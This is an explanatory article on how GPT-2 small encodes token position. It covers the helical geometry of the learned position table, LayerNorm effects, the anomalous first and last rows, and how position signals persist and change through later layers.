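# Learned position embeddings in GPT-2 small and how the model uses them

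## How GPT-2 small is told where each token stands

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in up to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time and, after each one, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens by their content and ignores their order, except that no token can look ahead to later ones. OpenAI therefore gave the model a table of 1,024 vectors called *position embeddings*, one for each place in the input, and the model adds each one to the vector for the token in that place. The model learned the values of these embeddings during training, so researchers have had to analyze the trained model to find out what shape they form (mostly a helix) and how the rest of the network uses them.

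### From text to vectors

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described four sizes of GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and trained them all on WebText, a collection of some 8 million web documents. GPT-2 small, the smallest, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, and about 124 million parameters, though the paper gives the figure as 117 million. A tokenizer splits text into *tokens* before the model processes it. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "sapiens" is split into "sap" and "iens". The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

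The model stores one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, the *token embedding*, and one for each place, the position embedding. Positions count from 0, as do layers and attention heads, so the last available place is position 1,023. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ is row $i$ of the position table, the model starts from

$$x_i = e_i + p_i.$$

The input vectors for the word "cat" at position 5 and at position 500 differ by exactly $p_{500} - p_5$. The model does not use the position table again after adding the position embeddings to the token embeddings.

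OpenAI's released code, a copy of which is on DagsHub, fills the position table with 1,024 × 768 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training then adjusts them along with every other weight to improve next-token prediction. Nothing in the code ties neighbouring rows together, so any similarity between them comes from training. The input can't exceed 1,024 tokens because the table's rows are numbered 0 to 1,023 and there is no row for a later position.

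### What a layer does

The sum $x_i$ is the first state of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice, first from attention and then from a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron):

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)).$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the position embedding added at the start can remain there through the last layer unless a later layer adds its negative.

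LN stands for *LayerNorm*, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts from a vector the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + 10^{-5}}} + \beta.$$

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, then applies the GELU function to each. GELU maps strongly negative inputs to about zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. A second matrix then converts the result back to 768 numbers. A *neuron* is one of the 3,072 intermediate units. It responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, so it can respond to position just as it can to a word.

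Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and L4H11, for instance, means head 11 in layer 4. A head turns the normalised vector at each position into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, using learned matrices and biases: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The *attention score* from position $i$ to position $j$ is

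$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

A final matrix maps this average back to 768 numbers. The sums stop at $i$ because of the *causal mask*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without this rule, the model could read the token it has to predict.

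### Why order would otherwise disappear

Take two inputs, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and suppose each word is one token. Remove both the position table and the mask. At "chase", a head compares one query with three keys. Say the scores come to 2 for "cats", 0 for "chase" and 1 for "dogs". The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output is

$$0.67\,v_{\text{cats}} + 0.09\,v_{\text{chase}} + 0.24\,v_{\text{dogs}}.$$

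In the second input the three words have the same embeddings, so they have the same scores and values. Only the order of addition changes, which does not affect the sum. "Cats" and "dogs" likewise get the same output in both inputs. The MLP does not change this, since it processes each position separately, so the next layer starts from the same three vectors. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) proves in general that shuffling the inputs of unmasked attention shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else.

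With the mask restored, "chase" can attend to "cats" and itself in the first input, and to "dogs" and itself in the second, so the outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) states this formally. Within a single layer, though, the mask still leaves some orders indistinguishable. In "cats dogs chase" and "dogs cats chase", the last token can attend to the same three words, so its output from the first layer is identical. The second layer can tell the two inputs apart because the first layer's output at "dogs" includes information from "cats" only in "cats dogs chase".

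In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues found that causal models with no position signal remained competitive with standard ones, and that probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations) could recover absolute position from them. They conjecture that such a model estimates how many tokens precede each one. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs a single masked head that recovers position. The head gives every token the same key, so at the $t$-th token, each of the $t$ available tokens gets a weight of $1/t$. If only the first token's value contains a 1, the head outputs $1/t$.

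GPT-2 small has a table of position embeddings, so it does not need to get position information from the causal mask. But it could have learned to use the mask as well, so the position information in a later layer may not all come from the table.

### Splitting a score into four parts

In layer 0 the residual stream is still just $e_i + p_i$, and the attention score can be multiplied out. Leave LayerNorm and the biases aside for a moment, and write $M$ for the product of the head's query and key matrices, with the factor $1/\sqrt{64}$ included:

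$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = p_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + e_i M e_j^\top.$$

The position-with-position term $p_i M p_j^\top$ is the same for every text. A head that always attends one place back could do so using this term alone. The token-with-token term $e_i M e_j^\top$ depends only on which two tokens are compared, wherever they appear. The two mixed terms combine the position of one token with the identity of the other. For example, they could let a comma attend to the start of the input, whatever words are there. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, wrote out this expansion for BERT-type models, which read text in both directions. They objected to the mixed terms because they thought a word has little to do with its absolute position in a text, and they built a model without those terms. The size of each term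 in GPT-2 has to be measured.

LayerNorm spoils the clean separation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the version that holds for the real model. The subtraction of the mean and the learned scale are linear steps and fold into $M$. The division is not linear, and it stays:

$$\frac{p_i M p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sigma(e_i + p_i),$$

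and likewise for the other three terms. For a given text the sum is still exact. The trouble is that $\sigma_i$ depends on the token and the position together, so even the "purely positional" term shifts somewhat with the words. Kamoda and colleagues also found that rare tokens tend to have embeddings with higher variance, which means the same position vector should count for a little less when a rare word stands on it. A positional term that holds for all texts is therefore an approximation, for which one has to assume some typical $\sigma$.

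The biases add two more terms. The query bias, multiplied by the key at $j$, raises or lowers the score of position $j$ equally for every position that attends to it, and this term also splits into a part from $p_j$ and a part from $e_j$. The key bias has no effect on the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which does not change the softmax output. The expansion applies only to layer 0, because from layer 1 on the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads and neurons, which have already mixed position and token information.

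### Fixed, learned and rotary positions

The original Transformer of 2017 used a formula. Each pair of coordinates in its position vectors holds the sine and cosine of $t/10000^{2i/d}$, where $t$ is the position, $d$ the length of the vector and $i$ the number of the pair, so that some pairs oscillate fast and others very slowly. As *Momentum Attention* (2026) derives, the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of cosines of the distance between them, and absolute position cancels out. (In a working model learned matrices stand between the two vectors, and the cancellation need not survive.) GPT-2, BERT and OPT replaced the formula with a learned table, according to the short history by Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek use *rotary* embeddings. A rotary model adds nothing to the residual stream. Inside each head it rotates pairs of coordinates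 in the query and the key by an angle proportional to position, which a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street compares to the hands of a clock. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$(R(m)\,q)\cdot(R(n)\,k) = q^\top R(n-m)\,k,$$

so only the offset $n-m$ enters the score. GPT-2's table had no such property built in. If its heads work with relative distance, they had to learn how.

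### Why study a model from 2019

Researchers study GPT-2 small partly because it is convenient. The weights and code are public, the model runs on a laptop, and new results can be compared with many earlier ones. A better reason for using it to study position is that the position signal enters as a separate vector, which an experimenter can delete, swap or feed in by itself. Kamoda and colleagues note that their split was possible only because GPT-2 learns absolute position embeddings, and a rotary model has no such vector to remove.

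The drawback is that the table and its geometry are specific to models with learned position embeddings. The behaviour that the table supports could carry over to other models, though the mechanism may differ. Examples include attention to the previous token and the heavy attention that many heads give to the first position (the *attention sink*). In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and pointed out that other models form sinks even though they lack at least one of these components.

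Findings about the causal mask seem the most likely to apply to current language models, which still have one. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, detected absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, where the rotary formula should have removed it. Part of the effect comes from the softmax denominator, which sums over $i+1$ terms at position $i$ and so changes with absolute position. The effect is strongest over the first five positions and small after about 25.

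### What stood at position 0 during training?

Interpretability researchers often put GPT-2's special end-of-text token in front of every input, and TransformerLens, a software library many of them use, has a setting for doing so. Some writers justify this by saying that OpenAI trained the model this way. If that were true, position 0 would have held the same token throughout training, and anything odd about position 0 might be due to that token rather than the position.

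There is little evidence that GPT-2 was trained with a start token at position 0. Radford and colleagues describe their data, tokenizer and architecture without mentioning a start token, and the released model code gives position 0 to whichever token comes first. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists token 50256 as both the beginning and the end marker, but that is a default in third-party software. In a bug report preserved in Lightrun's *GPT2 -- build_inputs_with_special_tokens lacking BOS and EOS tokens*, a Transformers user gave GPT-2 only this marker. The model's top predictions for the next token were a line break, "The", a quotation mark, "A" and "I", all plausible ways to open a document. So the marker very probably came before new documents in training, but not necessarily at position 0.

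During training, position 0 probably held all kinds of tokens, though OpenAI has not documented this. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI packed documents end to end into full-length windows with the marker between them. If it did the same for GPT-2, most windows began mid-document, on some ordinary token. Even if OpenAI had cut up each document separately, many windows would have started mid-document, because the average WebText document was longer than one window. WebText's 40 gigabytes over 8 million documents come to 5,000 bytes each, or roughly 1,250 tokens at four bytes a token.

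When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the first token's embedding to zero in the trained model, the attention sink kept 99.7% of its strength. When they replaced the first position vector with the second, it kept 3%. The sink in the trained model therefore depends mainly on position, not on the token. The test can't show whether OpenAI always put the same token first during training, because if it did, training could have stored the sink in either the token's embedding or the position vector. A study that always puts the marker first can't separate the effect of the token from the effect of its position.

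## The shape of the 1,024 position vectors

Researchers can study the position table, which has 1,024 rows and 768 columns, without running any text through the model. This avoids the difficulty with position 0 described above, because each row is the same whichever token appears at that position. Most of the rows lie along a smooth coil that winds around its axis about twice. Positions 0 and 1023 are exceptions, and the first hundred or so positions follow the coil more loosely.

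### Three directions out of 768

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) makes it possible to plot vectors of 768 numbers by finding the few directions along which they vary most. It subtracts the average vector from each vector and finds the direction along which the results spread out furthest. It then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Each direction accounts for a share of the *variance*, the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, a plot along them shows fairly accurately how the vectors are arranged.

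In GPT-2 small's position table, the first three directions account for about 90% of the variance. In a table of random numbers of the same size, the top three would account for 1% to 2%. As the position increases, the vectors trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, along these three directions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the discovery to Adam Scherlis in 2022 and Adam Yedidia in 2023.

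An idealised version of the helix is

$$p_t \approx m + c\,(t - 511.5)\,u + r\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{512}\right)v + r\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{512}\right)w.$$

Here $m$ is the average row, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions. At each step, the vector moves a distance $c$ along $u$ while it circles in the plane of $v$ and $w$ at radius $r$. One full turn takes about 512 positions, half the length of the table, so positions 100 and 356 are on opposite sides of the coil, while positions 100 and 612 are at the same angle and differ only along $u$.

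The vector turns by about 0.7 degrees from one position to the next, so neighbouring vectors are nearly the same. They are similar enough that the network in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, which was trained to break activations into separate features, used only about 50 features for the first 128 positions.

### Waves in the columns and in the similarities

People had noticed parts of this pattern before anyone plotted the helix. One sign of it was that single columns of the table, read from top to bottom, look like sine waves. The formula shows why. In column $k$ it becomes

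$$p_{t,k} \approx m_k + c\,u_k\,(t-511.5) + A_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{512} - \varphi_k\right),$$

a straight line plus a wave, in proportions that differ from column to column. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* sorts the 60 columns with the largest values and finds both extremes. Some columns are mostly straight lines, rising or falling. Others are waves that repeat every half-window, with their peaks spread almost evenly over the cycle. The real waves look more like zigzags of straight segments than true sines, so the formula is only an approximation.

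The other early sign was in the *cosine similarity* between rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, compared every position with every other and saw a periodic pattern in GPT-2's table. Luo and Love averaged the similarities by distance and got a smooth curve that falls, rises and falls again. A helix should produce such a curve. For positions $s$ and $t$, the dot product of the circular parts is

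$$r^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (s-t)}{512}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance between them. It is highest at distance 0, lowest at 256 and back at its maximum at 512. The axis term adds a slower change that also depends on where in the table the pair stands.

PCA can turn almost any set of smoothly drifting vectors into wave-like plots, so a helix in a PCA plot could in principle be an artifact of the method. However, waves also appear in the raw columns and the raw similarities, which don't involve PCA.

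Wang and Chen also tested how precisely the rows encode position. Using the first 512 rows, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a row's position from its 768 numbers. On rows left out of the fit, it was off by 1.03 positions on average. The formula had more coefficients than there were rows to fit, so it could have matched the training rows perfectly whatever they contained, and only the error on the left-out rows is informative. A similar classifier, given two rows, got their order wrong 1.56% of the time. More flexible models did worse on left-out rows. The linear formula used all 768 columns, so its accuracy may not come from the three helix directions alone.

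### The two ends of the table

Plots of the helix usually omit position 0 because it lies far from the rest. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda et al.) reports the variance of the 768 entries in each row, which for these vectors is roughly proportional to squared length. The variance is about the same for most positions, but exceptionally high at position 0 and exceptionally low at position 1023. The large vector at position 0 contributes to the attention sink, but the small one at position 1023 probably has no function.

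Kamoda and colleagues suspect that position 1023 was never properly trained. Because of the causal mask, a row can influence only the predictions made at its own position and at later ones. No position follows 1023, and checking a prediction made there would require a 1,025th token. If OpenAI's training windows held 1,024 tokens, the loss never depended on this row. The row would then still hold roughly its small random initial values, with a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$, or less if weight decay shrank it.

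The attention scores in layer 0 fit this account. Kamoda and colleagues computed the position-with-position term, without LayerNorm, for queries at positions 1019 to 1023. The curves for 1019 to 1022 nearly coincide, while the one for 1023 is flat and close to zero. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a small model whose last row is also near the origin, so this oddity is not unique to GPT-2 small.

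The early positions are also irregular, though less extremely. The helix is uneven at its start, as if the first vectors partly lay along other directions. Dropping positions 0 to 99 and running PCA again removes this unevenness and substantially raises the share of variance that three directions explain. A PCA of the first 100 positions alone finds a different set of three directions, so its plot is not an enlargement of the earlier one. The earliest vectors are widely spaced along these directions. In some individual columns, the first ten or so positions also follow a completely different pattern from the rest.

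The early vectors in the two-layer model are also longer than later ones. This may be partly because early rows get more training, a possibility raised in the post about that model. Through attention, row 0 can influence 1,023 predictions in a full window, and row 1000 only 23. But that number falls steadily along the whole table, whereas the irregularity fades within about 100 positions, so the amount of training can't be the full explanation.

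### Nearly constant length, and why it helps

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the length of every position vector and found that it varies only moderately after the first 100 positions. The lengths would vary more in a perfectly regular helix centred on the origin, because its ends would be further from the origin than its middle. The real coil must therefore narrow towards its ends, or the vectors' components in other directions must make up the difference.

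Gibson argued that constant length limits a problem caused by LayerNorm. Write $E$ for a token embedding and $P$ for a position embedding. Apart from constants and the subtraction of the mean, the first attention layer receives

$$\frac{E+P}{|E+P|} = \frac{E}{|E+P|} + \frac{P}{|E+P|}.$$

The denominator contains both vectors, so the size of the token's part can depend on where the token stands. A head that looks for a particular word would get a weaker signal from it at some positions than at others. The exact length of the sum follows from

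$$|E+P|^2 = |E|^2 + |P|^2 + 2\,|E|\,|P|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Gibson found that the cosine is never larger than 0.15, and that this maximum belongs to a "glitch token", an oddity of the vocabulary that hardly occurs in ordinary text. If the last term is small enough to drop, and if every position vector has about the same length $C$, then

$$|E+P| \approx \sqrt{|E|^2 + C^2}.$$

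The position no longer appears on the right-hand side.

As an invented example, suppose a word's embedding has length 4, a typical position embedding has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. Their sum has length $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$, so after normalisation to length 1 the token's part has length 4/5 = 0.8. At a position whose vector has length 9, the sum has length $\sqrt{97} \approx 9.85$, and the token's part shrinks to 0.41, about half its usual length. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* notes that this happens at position 0, where the large position vector reduces the token's share of the normalised sum.

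The approximation is good elsewhere. With the same invented lengths, the worst case is a cosine of 0.15, which would make the sum about 7% longer than the formula predicts. A position vector 5% longer or shorter than average would change the sum's length by less than 2%.

But Gibson's argument shows only that constant position lengths stop the position from rescaling the token's part. The length of the token's embedding still affects the size of the position's part. In the example, the position's part has length 3/5 = 0.6 for a word of length 4 and $3/\sqrt{45} \approx 0.45$ for a word of length 6. Rare words have longer embeddings, so they still weaken the position signal, even when all position vectors have the same length.

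It is also unclear whether training kept the lengths steady because of the benefit that Gibson's calculation shows. Points on a circle are all the same distance from its centre, so a table that encodes position mostly by angle would have fairly constant lengths anyway.

### Separate directions for position and token

Two vectors can be recovered from their sum if each is confined to its own set of directions. Suppose token vectors used only the first two of three coordinates and position vectors only the third. Then (2, 5, 0) plus (0, 0, 7) gives (2, 5, 7), and both can be read off exactly. If both used the same coordinate, a sum of 12 there could come from 5 and 7 or from 4 and 8. In GPT-2 small, token and position vectors use nearly separate directions.

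Gibson's small cosines are weaker evidence of it than they seem. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. GPT-2 small has over 51 million pairs of a token and a position, and among that many independent random pairs the largest cosine would be around 0.2, so a maximum of 0.15 is not remarkable.

*Singular value decomposition*, a close relative of PCA that does not subtract the average, ranks the directions in the position and token tables by how much of each table lies along them. About 30 directions capture nearly all of the position table, while the token table is spread over many more. Those 30 directions overlap mostly with the *least* important directions of the token table, which would not happen by chance.

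They also overlap a little with the most important token directions. This overlap probably comes from the average token embedding, which is unusually large, dominates the first singular direction, and has much of its size in the columns that the position table uses. Because the average is the same for every token, it adds a fixed offset to those columns and carries no information about which token is present.

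The separation is visible even in the raw columns, even though two sets of vectors can be at right angles while both use all 768 columns. *Positional encoding visualization* (2022) sorts the position table's columns by size and finds about 100 that are clearly active, another 100 or so that are weakly active, and little in the rest. The exact count depends on the plot, since narrowing the colour scale from ±0.05 to ±0.01 makes the same table look much noisier. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* shows that the 50 or so columns most important for position lie almost entirely along the 100 least important token directions.

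Adding $e_i$ and $p_i$ is therefore close to concatenating them. A head can read position by weighting mostly one small group of columns, and read the token from the others. The arrangement also supports Gibson's approximation. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance between position and token embeddings is, on average, 46 times smaller than the variance of the token embeddings, so the variances of the two vectors very nearly add.

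### Limits of reading the table alone

The position vectors could form a helix without any head using it, since the heads might rely on a less conspicuous feature of the same vectors. A direction's share of the variance is a particularly poor guide to whether heads use it, because they do not receive the raw table. LayerNorm first multiplies each column by a learned scale, and in layer 0 these scales shrink the position-heavy columns. Each head then applies its own query and key matrices, which can amplify a direction with little variance or ignore one with a lot.

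The 10% of variance outside the three main directions could therefore matter. Variance is a squared quantity, so the leftover part of a vector is typically about a third as long as the part inside the helix directions. One step along the idealised helix is far smaller, about an eightieth of the radius. A head that attends to the previous token has to tell neighbouring positions apart, and the leftover directions may separate them better than the helix does. Some of the leftover belongs to the irregular first hundred positions, but probably not all. In the averaged activations of GPT-2's middle layers, Ning and colleagues found clear position patterns along all six of the leading PCA directions they plotted. (They name the model as GPT-2 Large, although the 12 layers they describe match GPT-2 small.)

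*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* includes one test that runs text through the model. Keeping only the 60 strongest columns of the position table and setting the other 708 to zero leaves the model's prediction error almost unchanged. This does not show that the helix alone is sufficient, because 60 columns can hold up to 60 independent directions and the helix occupies only three.

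## Position in the later layers, measured by averaging

Position can be read directly from the weights only at the input. Once heads and neurons have added to the residual stream, researchers have to estimate position's share of it from activations. They either average the activations at each position over many texts, so that the effects of individual words cancel out, or use a text in which every word is the same. The helix remains through most of the network in an altered shape, and it has almost disappeared by the end of the last layer.

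### Averaging over many texts

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split every activation into four parts. Take $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, and let $h_{c,t}$ be the residual-stream vector at position $t$ of text $c$ in some chosen layer. Then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu,$$

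$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every text and position. The *positional mean* $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what the vectors at position $t$ share across texts, and the *context mean* $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what the vectors of one text share across positions, such as its topic. The residual is whatever remains, so the equation holds exactly for any model.

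Here is an invented example with two texts, three positions and a single number in place of each vector. The global mean is 5.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Context mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Text B | 3 | 4 | 11 | +1 |
| Positional mean | −3 | −1 | +4 | |

The 11 in text B is 5 + 4 + 1 plus a residual of 1. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1 in text A, and 0, −1 and 1 in text B.

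Each number in the table is the sum of a position value (0, 2 or 7) and a token value (1, 2 and 0 in text A; 3, 2 and 4 in text B). The positional means recover the position values exactly, minus their average of 3, because the token values at each position happen to average 2. In real texts, the average token value differs between positions, but the resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts.

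The same kind of split works on models with no position table. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies it to the queries, keys, values and layer outputs of other language models.

### The spiral from layer to layer

Song and Zhong found that the positional means trace a spiral in most layers of GPT-2. They estimated that, after discounting noise, the means occupy about 11 or 12 independent directions out of 768, averaged over the layers. They also proved a theorem that connects such a low number to smoothness. The three directions of the helix are therefore the most prominent part of the position signal, but not all of it.

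They also measured how large the positional part is compared with the activations as a whole, and got a *relative norm* of 0.84 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. This figure is a ratio of largest singular values, not a share of the variance. A largest singular value measures how far a set of vectors stretches along its strongest direction. If position produces a variance of 10 along one direction, and everything else produces 0.1 along each of the 768, the ratio is $\sqrt{10/10.1} \approx 0.995$, although position accounts for only 12% of the total variance. A high relative norm therefore means that position dominates the strongest direction, but the words may still account for most of the total variance.

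The ratio is 1.000 at the input and still 0.974 after eight layers. After the twelfth and last layer, it is 0.075, and the spiral has disappeared. Song and Zhong left out the first token, so its unusually long vector does not explain the drop.

It is plausible that the last layer loses position information, because its output is used only to predict the next token, and the likely next tokens depend little on whether the current one is at position 400 or 600. The ratio would also fall if the last layer left the position signal unchanged and added something much larger. Ning and colleagues found that the length of GPT-2's activations grows gradually through the network and then jumps in the last layer, so some of the fall probably comes from this growth.

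Their plots also suggest that some position information remains. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, taken from books published before 1919, and averaged the activations across passages. The wavy pattern of the position table was visible in every layer. This is compatible with Song and Zhong's low final ratio, because averaging removes most of what is particular to each passage, so a pattern that makes up a small part of any one vector can still be obvious in the average.

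The clear patterns in the middle layers appear in an average over both passages and layers 2 to 8. If each layer had moved position into entirely new directions, averaging over layers should have blurred these patterns. The position signal therefore seems fairly stable through the middle of the network, although averaging seven layers together would hide any smaller changes between them.

An attention head can also read position with little interference from topic, and vice versa. Song and Zhong report a cosine of about 0.05 between positional and context means. Random directions in 768 dimensions would have about the same cosine, so this doesn't show that training made the two more orthogonal.

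### One word, 1,024 times

The other way to isolate position is to remove the variety of words from the input. The experimenter feeds the model a single token, such as "hello", repeated 1,024 times, and subtracts the average over positions from the residual stream at layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde p^{(\ell)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t - \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{s=0}^{1023} h^{(\ell)}_s.$$

The result is the *extended position embedding* at that layer. At the input it equals the original position embedding minus the average row of the table, since the token embedding cancels. In later layers, averaging over 100 different repeated tokens gives almost the same vectors as using one, so the choice of token makes little difference there either.

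The trick depends on GPT-2's position table. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows why it fails for models with rotary embeddings or no position signal at all. In these models, a repeated token starts with the same vector at every position, so all the values that a head averages are identical. Their weighted average is that same value, whatever the weights, and the positions stay identical in every later layer. Consistent with this, *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repetition makes the lengths and variances of the activations nearly uniform across positions in Qwen3-4B, a rotary model, and BLOOM, which encodes distance in its attention scores.

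For the same reason, the method misses position information that comes from the causal mask. In ordinary text, the mask can supply this information because later tokens average over more words. When all the words are the same, every average is the same, so the mask alone provides no information. Extended position embeddings therefore contain only position information that came from the table, including anything later layers computed from it. Positional means from real texts also include information from the mask and anything else that varies with position, such as the typical wording of openings if the texts start at the beginning of a document.

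When "hello" is repeated, position 500 also holds its 501st copy. Because GPT-2 small has heads that respond to repeated tokens, we can't use this method to distinguish a count of positions from a count of copies.

### The same directions, a different helix

At layer 2, the extended position embeddings form a helix again. Their three strongest singular directions span a three-dimensional space, as do those of the original embeddings, and the *canonical angles* between the two spaces are 8°, 9° and 10°. The first canonical angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Identical spaces have angles of 0°, and two random three-dimensional spaces within 768 dimensions would typically have angles above 80°.

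The two helices therefore lie in almost the same space, but they clearly diverge when plotted together. For example, the vector for position 300 in the layer 2 residual stream differs from $p_{300}$ in the original table. The later vectors are also sparser, with about a third as many entries far from zero, and it is not clear why.

Song and Zhong compared whole vectors for random tokens, and those vectors include the token as well as the position. This would explain why they describe the embeddings at layers 0 and 1 as nearly orthogonal, while the angles here are small.

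Layer 0 changes the token part a great deal. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested the effect of subtracting the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. Over 3,000 documents, the model's average loss (its prediction error) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. So later layers mostly get the word from what layer 0 has added, rather than from the original embedding. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the existing one, the cosine between the original vector and the sum is only about 0.1, even though the sum still contains the original in full.

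Whole-vector cosines are a poor guide to position for two other reasons. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three of a model's dimensions often dominate the cosine. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, so even unrelated words tend to have high cosines.

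Even a comparison of position alone could give both results at once, because canonical angles compare planes while cosines compare individual points. If a circle is rotated by 90° within its own plane, every point ends up perpendicular to where it was, as seen from the centre, but the plane does not move.

### A second position code outside the helix

Three directions are too few to show everything that happens to position in the early layers. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* that a few heads in GPT-2 small write position into new directions.

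They averaged each head's output by token instead of by position. For example, they took a head's average output for "the" over a large collection of text and subtracted it from the head's output at each "the". The remainder shows how the output varies between occurrences of the same token. For four heads in layer 1 (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8 and L1H10) and one in layer 2 (L2H7), a fixed linear function of the position table accounted for 61% to 67% of this variation.

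These heads write most of their positional output in directions the table barely uses, so they are not simply amplifying the position signal already in the residual stream. Adler and colleagues took the ten leading PCA directions of the table for positions 8 to 191, which hold 99.8% of the table's variance over that range. Amplified copies would lie within those directions, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance in each head's positional output did. This output ranged from about the same size as the table's own signal to nearly twice as large.

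Each head writes position as a smooth curve in roughly two dimensions. One coordinate rises or falls steadily with position, and the other traces an arc. L1H2 and L1H10 write into largely the same directions, while the directions used by L1H8 and L2H7 hardly overlap.

The model makes some use of this second code. Adler and colleagues removed the 20 directions that held most of it from the five heads' outputs and left the original position embeddings in place. This raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0011 for removing 20 random directions and 0.0003 for removing the same 20 directions from other layer 1 heads. The increase was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028. The effect is small, but the original embeddings evidently could not fully replace the removed information.

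The heads write a lot of position information outside the original directions, yet the strongest directions at layer 2 are still within 10° of them. The range of positions probably explains this. Positions 8 to 191 cover only about a third of one turn of the helix, so the table varies much less there than over all 1,024 positions. Over the full range, the old helix could still dominate the top three directions at layer 2, while the new curves occupy weaker ones. Song and Zhong's estimate of 11 or 12 directions is large enough to include both.

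### What ends up in the residual

These averages describe the effect of position on a typical token. Suppose a neuron writes 10 when a comma appears in the first 20 positions and 0 otherwise, and one token in 20 is a comma. The positional mean at those positions would rise by 0.5, though each token receives either 10 or 0. The rest of the neuron's effect, including its dependence on commas, would mostly be in the residual.

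Song and Zhong call the residual "not negligible" and leave it unexplained. Its size is not by itself evidence that positions and tokens interact. The worked example above had residuals even though every number was the sum of a position value and a token value. GPT-2's input also has residuals, even though each vector there is exactly $e_i + p_i$. The context mean captures only what a text's tokens have in common, so most of what distinguishes one word from the next goes into the residual.

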